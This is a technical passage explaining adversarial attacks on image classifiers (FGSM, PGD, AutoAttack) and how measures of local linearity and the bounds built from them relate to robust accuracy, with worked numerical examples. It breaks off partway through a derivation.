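# Local linearity and adversarial robustness: the measures, the bounds built on them, and how well they predict robust accuracy

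## Adversarial attacks, robust accuracy and the case of a linear classifier

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Ordinary image classifiers have almost none. A network that labels 95% of test photographs correctly can get all of them wrong when an attacker shifts each pixel by up to about 3% of its range, a change people hardly notice.

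Researchers measure local linearity, and sometimes train for it, to explain or reduce this weakness. A network is locally linear at an input if a straight-line approximation, based on the network's slope at that input, predicts its output or loss well for every small change an attacker could make. Linearity is appealing because a straight line's value and slope at one point determine its value everywhere else. Whether a more linear network also resists attacks better is a separate question. This section defines the terms needed to answer it and works through an example simple enough to solve by hand.

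### The classifier, its loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes one number, called a logit, for each of K classes. It predicts the class with the largest of the logits z₁ to z_K. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so x is a list of 3,072 numbers and the model returns ten logits.

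To get probabilities, the model exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class y:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The loss is near zero when the model assigns the correct class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero.

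Training adjusts the model's weights to push this loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push the loss up. The main tool for that is the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image instead of the weights. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out for cross-entropy:

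$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

A small step along this gradient tends to lower the correct logit relative to the others, with the most weight on the incorrect classes that already have the highest probabilities. One weakness of the formula is that every coefficient approaches zero as p_y approaches 1.

### Attacks inside the perturbation ball

An attacker with no limits could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, which would not test the model's robustness. Researchers therefore restrict the attacker to a perturbation ball, the set of allowed changes to an input. Usually each pixel value may change by at most ε, which makes the ball a box. The usual ε is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means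 eight brightness levels up or down. An adversarial example is an image altered within these limits that the model gets wrong although it got the original right.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. Writing θ for the weights and S for the ball, they look for

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

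The attacker tries to find the inner maximum, and the trainer adjusts the model's weights to make that maximum as small as possible. Finding the exact maximum for a deep network takes too much computation, so every practical attack approximates it.

The cheapest approximation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

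$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear across the ball. When the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the ball, and FGSM can't adjust because it computes the gradient only once.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) corrects course by taking many smaller steps of size α and recomputing the gradient at each one:

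$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\right)$$

Here Π is the projection. Any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its original goes back to the nearest permitted value. The attack often begins at a random point in the ball, and a careful evaluator runs it from several. FGSM is the special case with one step of size ε from the original image. (The name is a little misleading, since the attack climbs the loss.)

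PGD's reputation rests on an experiment in which Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated points of this kind might exist that gradient steps would not reach.

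The same work established adversarial training, which remains the basis of the strongest defences. For each batch of training images, the procedure runs an attack such as PGD on the current model, then updates the weights on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to every weight update. Training on FGSM examples takes far less computation.

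### Why accuracy under attack is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. A perfect attack would find an adversarial example whenever the ball contains one, and accuracy under that attack would be the true robust accuracy. PGD can miss adversarial examples. Any example it finds can be checked by running the model on it, but when it finds none, the ball may still contain one. PGD accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for the same test images.

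The excess can be large. Croce and Hein trace many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a model's logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but p_y then rounds to 1 and the input gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. This is a simple form of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks fail on a model that still has adversarial examples. On one CIFAR-10 model whose gradients vanished in this way, accuracy was 79.67% under an improved PGD using cross-entropy and 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

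That broader set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built as a standard test with no settings to tune. It runs four attacks:

- a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes, applied to cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that does not change when someone rescales the logits;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

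AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Across 49 published models, it gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. In 13 cases, the drop exceeded ten points. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost comparatively little accuracy, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Newer models show the same thing on a smaller scale. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports both PGD and AutoAttack accuracy for a set of robust ImageNet classifiers, all tested on the same 1,000 images at 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher than under AutoAttack. Differences of this size can change the ranking of models with similar accuracy. One WideResNet scored 48.4% under PGD, compared with 46.0% for a small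 vision transformer, but under AutoAttack the transformer scored higher, 43.1% to 42.4%. AutoAttack's ordering is the better reference for checking whether a linearity score ranks models correctly.

For some networks, certificates give a useful lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in the ball changes the predicted class, so the true robust accuracy is at least the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. One small CIFAR-10 network on the public leaderboard RobustBench has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two values. But that network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. The best-performing models have no comparably tight lower bound, and their published robust accuracy is the accuracy that remains under the strongest attack so far.

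### The best models so far

On 2 April 2026, the best robust accuracy in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table was 73.71%, for perturbations of up to 8/255. The model that achieved it is a very large WideResNet from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images, and it classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it in first place. A network with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack.

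The documentation of *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) gives 59.68% as the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, for a vision transformer with 78.62% clean accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 has 76.52% clean accuracy and, again, 0% robust accuracy. These records have stood for a while. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) noted in July that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

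Bunzel reports higher figures, 75.28% for CIFAR-10 and 62.12% for ImageNet. Both are raw AutoAttack scores for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. When evaluators tailored the attack to that operation, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below the record. The ImageNet entry is now 58.92%. AutoAttack is much more reliable than plain PGD, but its results are also upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

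### A linear classifier, solved exactly

None of this uncertainty arises for a linear classifier with two classes. It computes a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel value, and b is a constant. If the model has two logits, f is the difference between them. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Suppose the correct class is the positive one. The score is then also the margin, the amount it can fall before the label flips.

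A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products w_iδ_i. Each δ_i lies between −ε and ε, so the most that any one pixel value can take off the score is ε|w_i|. The attacker can reach that limit for all of them at once by setting δ_i = −ε sign(w_i). Therefore

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} f(x+\delta) = f(x) - \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = f(x) - \varepsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

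Changing each pixel by at most ε can reduce a linear classifier's margin by at most ε times the L1 norm of its weights (the sum of their absolute values). FGSM finds the worst perturbation in one step, so the classifier's accuracy under FGSM is its true robust accuracy, provided no pixel is so close to 0 or 1 that the valid range cuts the perturbation short.

For example, a linear classifier for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image might have 3,072 weights, each 0.01 in absolute value, and a margin of 0.5. The L1 norm of the weights is then 30.72. At ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 0.0314 × 30.72 ≈ 0.96, from 0.5 to about −0.46, and the label flips. Each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003 to the fall. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that, for a given average weight size, the worst change grows in proportion to the number of input values while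 ε stays fixed, so many invisible changes to the input add up to a large change in the score.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 8/255, the contributions mostly cancel. The score typically moves by ε times the square root of the sum of squared weights, or about 0.017. That is 55 times smaller than the worst case (roughly the square root of 3,072). The margin is nearly 29 times this typical movement, so tests with random noise would practically never produce an error.

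In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, training on random noise protected a network against FGSM much less than training on FGSM examples did. The network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training, 86.2% after training on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 17.9% after training on FGSM examples.

An experiment on real data agrees with the linear calculation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, an attack that is exact for linear classifiers. They also argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, but that claim needs separate evidence from trained networks.

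The score of logistic regression is linear in the input, but its loss, log(1 + exp(−f)), is slightly curved. In the worked example, the attack raises the loss by 0.48, from 0.47 to 0.95, while the linear estimate from the input gradient at the clean image is a rise of only 0.36. A linearity measure computed on the loss will therefore show some error even for a linear classifier.

The linear classifier keeps its label under every perturbation in the ball if its margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. Doubling the weights and the constant together does not affect this, because both the margin and ε‖w‖₁ double. If the ball is reduced to 4/255, the score falls by at most 0.48, just under the margin of 0.5, so the label is provably safe. A second classifier with a gentler slope (weights of size 0.005) and the same margin also loses at most 0.48 at the full 8/255, so it keeps its label there. Both classifiers have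 exactly linear scores, and a linearity measure applied to those scores would rate both as perfect. Only the second is robust at this image at 8/255, so determining robustness also requires the slope and the margin.

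## How local linearity is measured

Unlike the linear classifiers of the previous section, deep networks have scores that are not exactly linear in the input. Researchers measure this departure from linearity in several ways. Some measures compare values of the loss and others compare gradients. They also use different points of the perturbation ball, so they can give different results for the same network.

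A loss with only two inputs is enough to show how. Let the attacker change each coordinate by at most 0.1, and let the loss be

$$\ell(\delta) = \ell_0 + \delta_1 + 10\,\delta_2^2$$

This loss is linear in the first coordinate and quadratic in the second. Its gradient is (1, 20δ₂), which equals (1, 0) at the unperturbed input and (1, 2) at the point (0, 0.1). The strongest attack moves both coordinates to their limits and raises the loss by 0.2. FGSM achieves only half that increase because the second entry of the gradient is zero at the unperturbed input, so it leaves the second coordinate unchanged.

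### The linearity error γ

The most direct measure compares the loss with its straight-line prediction throughout the ball and keeps the largest gap. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define it as

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\,\right|$$

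For the example loss, the linear approximation is ℓ₀ + δ₁. The loss differs from this approximation by 10δ₂², which is largest at δ₂ = ±0.1, so γ = 0.1.

For a real network, Qin and colleagues search for the maximum gap the way an attacker searches for an adversarial example. They run 50 steps of PGD, but increase the gap instead of the loss, and use the Adam optimiser to set the size of each step. Each step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Computing the gradient at the clean image brings the total to a little over 50 of each per image. The search must start away from the clean image, because the gap and its gradient are both zero there.

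Like any PGD search, this one can miss the maximum, so the computed γ may be lower than the true γ. The main use of γ is in an upper bound on the adversarial loss, which the next section derives, and underestimating γ can make that bound too low.

γ has the same units as the loss, which makes it easy to interpret. It also ignores the sign of the gap: a loss that bends below the line counts the same as one that bends above it. Change the worked loss to ℓ₀ + δ₁ − 10δ₂² and γ is still 0.1, but the attacker can now raise the loss by only 0.1 instead of 0.2.

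### Gradient alignment

If the loss is linear across the ball, its gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, turn this into a test. They take the gradient at the image and at a random nearby point, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x),\; \nabla_x \ell(x+\eta)\big)\right]$$

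Each entry of η is a random number between −ε and ε, and the average is over both the dataset and η. The result is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are almost perpendicular. Using one random point per image requires two forward and two backward passes.

In the worked loss, the cosine between the gradients (1, 0) and (1, 2) is 1/√5, or about 0.45, which is the lowest value in the ball. The average over random points is 0.72.

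An alignment score of 1 doesn't prove that the loss is linear. For example, the loss ℓ₀ + δ₁ + 4δ₁² curves only along the direction of its gradient. The gradient always points the same way, so alignment is exactly 1 throughout the ball, but its length varies from 0.2 to 1.8 and γ is 0.04.

A low cosine is also weak evidence of nonlinearity when the loss is nearly flat. In *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 26/255 with a heavy penalty on misaligned gradients. The networks collapsed into constant classifiers with 10% accuracy. A constant function is perfectly linear, yet the misalignment (one minus the cosine) rose to 1. The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the gradients, and tiny gradients can point in any direction. If everything except ℓ₀ in the worked loss is divided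 by 1,000, the attacker can raise the loss by only 0.0002, but the cosine is still 0.45.

PertAlign, a newer variant of gradient alignment from *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), adds almost no computation to training. Training on single-step attacks already computes one gradient per image to build the attack and another at the attacked image to update the weights. PertAlign extends the second calculation by one layer, back to the pixels, and takes the cosine between the two pixel gradients. Its second point lies along the attack's path, whereas ordinary gradient alignment chooses its second point at random.

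### The three-point error

Linearity also has a definition that needs no gradients. On a straight line, the value at any point between two ends is the weighted average of the values at the ends. Abad Rocamora and colleagues draw two random points x_a and x_b from the ball and a random weight t between 0 and 1, and check whether the loss obeys this rule:

$$E = \Big(\ell(x_c) - (1-t)\,\ell(x_a) - t\,\ell(x_b)\Big)^2, \qquad x_c = (1-t)\,x_a + t\,x_b$$

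The worked loss equals ℓ₀ + 0.1 at both ends of the segment from (0, −0.1) to (0, 0.1). At the midpoint (t = 0.5), interpolation therefore gives ℓ₀ + 0.1, but the actual loss is ℓ₀. The gap is 0.1, and its square is 0.01.

That segment is the worst case. For random ends and a random weight, the average is only 0.00036, about 28 times smaller, since most random segments are shorter and most weights fall away from the middle. The square also makes small gaps look smaller still. (In the formal definition, Abad Rocamora and colleagues leave the gap unsquared, while the training algorithm squares it. Numbers from the two versions aren't comparable.)

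This measure takes the least computation of the general-purpose measures, with three forward passes and no backward passes. It also adds little computation as a training penalty, because it doesn't require differentiating a gradient.

The exact way of computing the measure seems to matter little. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried fixing t at 0.5, averaging two sets of points, and searching for the worst t with ten PGD steps. Throughout a run of FGSM training, these variants differed from the original measure only by a roughly constant factor.

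The choice of end points matters more. To save memory, they also tested a version in which one end is always the FGSM point, and they gave an example of a function on which it fails. The function has two flat pieces that meet in a fold, and the fold runs through the FGSM point. Every segment that ends there stays on one side of the fold, so the error is zero even though the function is not linear.

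The three-point error and the cosines respond at different times, even with random end points. Teymourian and colleagues tracked them during an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 that ended with the network losing its robustness to PGD. Both cosines began to drop about 50 weight updates before the network's FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly diverged, and the three-point error reacted later than the cosines.

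### Curvature and the change of the gradient along a path

When a smooth loss departs from a straight line, its gradient changes from place to place. Second derivatives describe how. They form a square table called the Hessian, H, with one entry for each pair of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million. Researchers therefore estimate only the effect of H along a chosen direction v, from the difference between two gradients a small distance h apart:

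$$H v \approx \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x + h v) - \nabla_x \ell(x)}{h}$$

In the worked example, a step of 0.1 along the second coordinate changes the gradient of the loss by (0, 2). The estimate is therefore 2/0.1 = 20, which equals the second derivative in that direction. The estimate along the first coordinate is zero.

The estimate covers only the direction of the step, so the choice of step is critical. CURE, a curvature penalty that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the FGSM perturbation. As Andriushchenko and Flammarion write it, the penalty is the squared length of the gradient difference:

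$$\left\|\nabla_x \ell(x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\right\|_2^2$$

Computing it takes two forward and two backward passes. Its value on the worked loss is zero because FGSM moves only along the first coordinate, where the loss is linear. The measure uses the FGSM direction because trained networks have been observed to curve most along the gradient, an observation Qin and colleagues also cite. The worked loss was deliberately chosen as an exception to this pattern.

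For a smooth loss and a small ball, the Hessian also ties the earlier measures together:

- The gap behind γ is about half of δᵀHδ, so γ is about the largest absolute value that this half can take in the ball.
- The three-point gap, before squaring, is about t(1 − t)/2 times dᵀHd in absolute value, where d is the difference between the two ends. Abad Rocamora and colleagues prove this relation and the one for γ.
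- One minus the cosine is about half the squared length of the part of Hη that is perpendicular to the gradient, divided by the squared length of the gradient. Teymourian and colleagues derive the equivalent formula for PertAlign.

The formula for the cosine explains both of its failures above. It includes only the perpendicular part of the curvature, so curvature along the gradient has no effect on the score. It also divides by the squared gradient length, which makes the score very sensitive when the gradient is short.

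Another measure follows the gradient along a whole path. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, divide a perturbation v into 100 equal steps and compare the gradient of the network's outputs N at each step with the gradient at the start:

$$r_i = \frac{\left\|\nabla N(x) - \nabla N(x + \tfrac{i}{100}v)\right\|}{\left\|\nabla N(x)\right\|}$$

They also report the change from each step to the next, divided by the same starting length. Measuring the full path takes 101 forward and 101 backward passes.

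In the worked loss, the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2) along the path from (0, 0) to (0, 0.1), so the total change is 2, or 200% of the starting gradient. But each step changes it by only 0.02. The stepwise measure can be small even when the gradient changes a lot over the whole path, and taking more steps makes it smaller. Only the total shows whether the starting gradient still approximates the gradient at the end. Both versions measure change along one path, not across the rest of the ball.

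### Why ReLU networks can score badly

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit's input changes sign, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its logits are exactly linear. When a unit's input does change sign, the logits follow a different linear function. Melamed and colleagues use "microscopic" for the distance over which no unit switches and "mesoscopic" for the larger distance at which adversarial examples typically lie.

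Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, count exactly the linear pieces along any straight line between two inputs. In their small example, a network takes a person's age and income in thousands of dollars, computes two sums, and applies a ReLU to each. As the person goes from age 20 and an income of 30 to age 30 and an income of 50, the first sum rises from −1 to 2 and crosses zero a third of the way along. The second falls from 4 to −2 and crosses zero at two thirds, so the line has three pieces. For a deeper network, the algorithm finds the crossings in the first layer, then looks for new crossings of the next layer inside each piece, and repeats this for each later layer.

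In principle, the number of pieces can grow as the number of units per layer raised to the power of the number of ReLU layers. In practice, most units don't switch along a given line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often finishes in seconds for networks with over 60,000 units. On the line between a black image and a CIFAR-10 test image, three convolutional networks still averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces.

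The count does not measure how much the slope changes at each switch. Replacing the parabola in the worked loss with 11 equal straight pieces whose ends lie on it gives a function that is exactly linear wherever δ₂ is within about 0.009 of zero. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks. But γ at radius 0.1 is 0.099, almost the same as for the smooth parabola, and the cosine between the gradients at the centre and the edge is 0.48. With 101 pieces, about nine times as many, γ is 0.100 and the cosine is 0.45, so the function is about as far from linear as before.

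A ReLU network can be perfectly linear within a microscopic distance of an input and badly non-linear at distance ε. Each time a ReLU switches on or off, the gradient changes slightly, and these changes can add up or cancel. A count of linear pieces should therefore be paired with a measure of gradient change. Sotoudeh and Thakur computed one along the lines from test images to their FGSM examples. They took the difference between the gradient at the image and the gradient on each later piece, weighted by the length of the piece. It averaged more than 250%, which is too large to have come from small changes that mostly cancelled.

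The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives at a single point are zero almost everywhere and can't be used to measure local linearity. Gradient differences over a distance of ε still work. Qin and colleagues avoided the problem in their networks by replacing ReLU with softplus, a smooth function of nearly the same shape.

### Three choices that change the answer

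Two researchers can apply the same formula to the same network and get very different numbers. The differences are largest when one tests the worst direction and the other tests a random one. In the worked loss, which has two inputs, the gap between the loss and the straight line is 0.1 at worst and 0.033 at an average random point, a ratio of three. The ratio can be much larger for an image, which has thousands of inputs. If a loss curves in a single direction, and that direction spreads evenly over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, the worst gap is 9,216 times the average random one. A factor of 3,072 comes from the same cancellation that made random noise 55 times weaker than the attack on the linear classifier. The factor here is about 55 squared because the gap grows with the square of the movement. The remaining factor of three arises because a uniformly random point usually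 lies well inside the box, while the worst point is at a corner.

Real networks show the same tendency. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the gap at 512 CIFAR-10 test images with ε = 8/255 and found it much larger along FGSM perturbations than along random ones, both for a normally trained network and for one trained on PGD attacks. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that lines toward FGSM examples also tend to cross more linear pieces than random lines do. Gradient alignment and the three-point error use random points, so a good score on either is weak evidence of local linearity at the points an attacker would choose. γ is computed with a 50-step search for the worst case, though the search may not find it.

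The choice between loss and logits matters because cross-entropy itself is curved. For the two-class linear classifier of the previous section, γ is 0.114 on the loss and zero on the logits. The cosine alignment of the loss gradients is still 1, because with two classes and linear logits the gradient always lies along the weights. With three or more classes, the loss gradient mixes the gradients of several logits in proportions that depend on the predicted probabilities, so it can change direction even when every logit is exactly linear.

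Researchers usually apply γ, gradient alignment and the three-point error to the loss. Counts of linear pieces and the relative gradient change of Melamed and colleagues describe the network's outputs instead. A network can appear nearly linear in its loss but curved in its outputs, or the reverse, without either result being wrong. A cross-entropy attack tries to increase the loss, while the output logits determine the predicted label.

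Measured linearity also depends on the radius. Halving the radius in the worked loss, from 0.1 to 0.05, cuts γ to a quarter, 0.025. It also cuts the three-point error across the second coordinate to a sixteenth, from 0.01 to 0.0006, and raises the cosine between the gradients at the centre and the edge from 0.45 to 0.71. Almost any smooth network will look linear if the ball is small enough, so a score at 2/255 is weak evidence about robustness to attacks at 8/255.

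Perturbations with the same ε can also differ in Euclidean length. Andriushchenko and Flammarion started from perturbations that changed every pixel value by 8/255, then set some of the changes back to zero. The largest change to any pixel value was still 8/255, but the perturbation became shorter, and the gap shrank with it. A uniformly random point in the ball is only about 58% as far from the center as a corner is, so measures that use such points test a shorter distance than ε suggests.

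### Why a linearity score leaves out the slope

Two changes to the worked loss show what the scores don't measure. One multiplies the whole loss by ten, and the other replaces δ₁ with 100δ₁, which makes the loss steeper only in that coordinate.

| | Worked loss | Everything × 10 | δ₁ replaced by 100δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity error γ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Three-point error across the second coordinate | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
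| Second derivative along the second coordinate | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Cosine between gradients at (0, 0) and (0, 0.1) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9998 |
| Relative gradient change between the same points | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Largest loss increase an attacker can cause | 0.2 | 2 | 10.1 |

Multiplying the loss by ten raises γ tenfold and the three-point error a hundredfold, because that error is squared. The cosine and the relative gradient change stay the same, because they depend on the shape of the loss but not its scale. Yet an attacker can now increase the loss by ten times as much.

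With the steeper slope, the attacker can raise the loss by 10.1 instead of 0.2, about 50 times as much. γ, the three-point error and the second derivative don't change, because adding a straight line to a function doesn't affect how far it departs from one. It doesn't move the kinks of a ReLU network either, so the count of pieces would also stay the same. The cosine improves from 0.45 to 0.9998, and the relative gradient change improves from 2 to 0.02. In a sense this is correct, since the loss is closer to linear relative to its slope. But a reader who used these two measures to judge robustness would prefer the loss that is by far the most vulnerable of the three.

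Cross-entropy weakens this separation between linearity and slope somewhat. Because it curves whenever the logits move, a steep slope tends to show up as curvature too. Qin and colleagues prove that, for any perturbation δ in the ball,

$$\left|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\,\big(\gamma + |e(\delta)|\big)}$$

where p_y is the probability on the correct class and e(δ) is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If that error is small and the model is confident in the right answer, a small γ forces the predicted loss increase to be small as well. For the linear classifier above, with p_y = 0.62 and γ = 0.114, the formula without the error term gives a limit of about 0.61, and the true value is 0.364.

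The guarantee is only as reliable as the estimate of γ and the quadratic approximation, and it does not hold for every loss function. It also fails when γ is measured on the logits. The two linear classifiers at the end of the previous section both have γ = 0 on the logits, but a perturbation of size 8/255 changes the predicted label of one of them.

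## From linearity error to a bound on adversarial loss

A linearity score doesn't measure how steeply the loss rises, so it can't show on its own how much an attacker can raise the loss. Combining the score with the slope gives an upper limit on the loss under attack. If that limit is low enough, it guarantees that the attack can't change the predicted label.

### The slope term plus γ

Qin and colleagues derive the limit by splitting the change in loss into two parts. For any perturbation δ in the ball,

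$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x) + \Big(\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\Big)$$

The first part is the change that the input gradient predicts. The part in brackets is the gap between the true loss and that prediction, and γ is the largest size of this gap anywhere in the ball. The absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values, so

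$$\left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)\right| \le \left|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)\right| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

This is Proposition 4.1 of their paper. (A NeurIPS reviewer called it trivial, and the proof is indeed only two lines long.) The attacker chooses δ, so the first term on the right can be as large as the ball allows. As with the linear classifier, the maximum is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the slope term. Therefore

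$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \;\le\; \ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the worst-case rise in the loss. At the FGSM perturbation, the linear approximation rises by the full slope term, so the true loss rises by at least the slope term minus γ. The worst-case rise is at most the slope term plus γ, so FGSM comes within 2γ of the best possible attack. If γ is small compared with the slope term, the upper bound is nearly exact and a single gradient step is nearly optimal.

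The previous section's example used the loss ℓ₀ + δ₁ + 10δ₂² with changes of up to 0.1. The slope term and γ are both 0.1, so the bound on the rise in loss is 0.2, which is also the true worst rise.

The derivation uses the gradient only at the clean image, so it also holds for ReLU networks unless that image lies exactly on a kink.

### From the loss to the label

A cross-entropy loss below log 2 (about 0.693) means that the probability on the correct class is above one half. All the other classes then share less than one half, and none of them can win. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) gives this short proof for any number of classes. Combined with the bound, it yields a test for a single image. If

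$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon, x) < \log 2$$

then no perturbation in the ball can change the predicted label.

Consider the linear classifier from the first section, whose clean loss was 0.474. At ε = 4/255, the slope term is 0.182 and γ is 0.028, so the total is 0.684 and the label is safe. At ε = 8/255, the slope term is 0.364 and γ is 0.114, so the total is 0.952 and the image fails the test. That result is correct, because the attack flips the label.

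The more confident a model is in the correct class on the clean input, the more its loss can rise before misclassification becomes possible, at ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A model that puts 90% on the correct class has a clean loss of 0.105, which leaves 0.588 for the slope term and γ together. At 60%, only 0.182 is left. Even with γ at zero, the L1 norm of the gradient must stay below 18.7 in the first case and 5.8 in the second for the bound to rule out misclassification at 8/255.

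If each γ is correct, the share of test images that pass is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Averaging the loss bounds across images and comparing that average with log 2 gives a much weaker guarantee than testing each image separately. For example, two images with bounds of 0.1 and 1.1 have an average of 0.6, which is below log 2, but only the first image passes.

With more than two classes, the test is stricter than necessary. A ten-class model that puts 40% on the correct class and spreads the rest evenly is right by a wide margin, but its loss is 0.916, so it fails the test even without an attack. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid this with a different loss, the largest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class. This loss is negative exactly when the model is right, so the threshold is zero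 for any number of classes. When applied to the score of a two-class linear classifier, their test reduces to the exact rule from the first section, that the label is safe if the margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁.

Finlay and Oberman derive three conditions for robustness from their bound: the clean loss must be well below the threshold, the gradient must be small, and the linear approximation must be accurate. Meeting one condition by worsening another does not help. Their example is a form of defensive distillation, an early defence, that divides all the logits by a large number. This shrinks the gradients, but it also makes the predicted probabilities more equal, which raises the clean loss towards the threshold. Dividing the linear classifier's logits by ten cuts its slope term at 8/255 from 0.364 to 0.047, but it also shrinks the gap between the clean loss and log 2 from 0.219 to 0.025, so the image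 still fails the test.

### Whether a small γ also limits the slope

Qin and colleagues use γ to bound the slope term, as described in the previous section. If this bound holds, a small γ and a small clean loss are enough for robustness. The proof shows what the bound depends on.

It starts from the gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction, written R(δ), and approximates that gap by a quadratic term:

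$$R(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G\,\delta + e(\delta)$$

G is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. It contains the second derivatives that the loss would have if the logits were exactly linear in the input, so it includes the curvature of cross-entropy but not that of the network. The error e(δ) contains everything G leaves out. The gap is never larger than γ, so ½δᵀGδ is at most γ + |e(δ)|.

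Now let Δz_i be the change in logit i that the network's gradient predicts for the perturbation δ, and let m be the average of these changes, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For cross-entropy, two identities hold:

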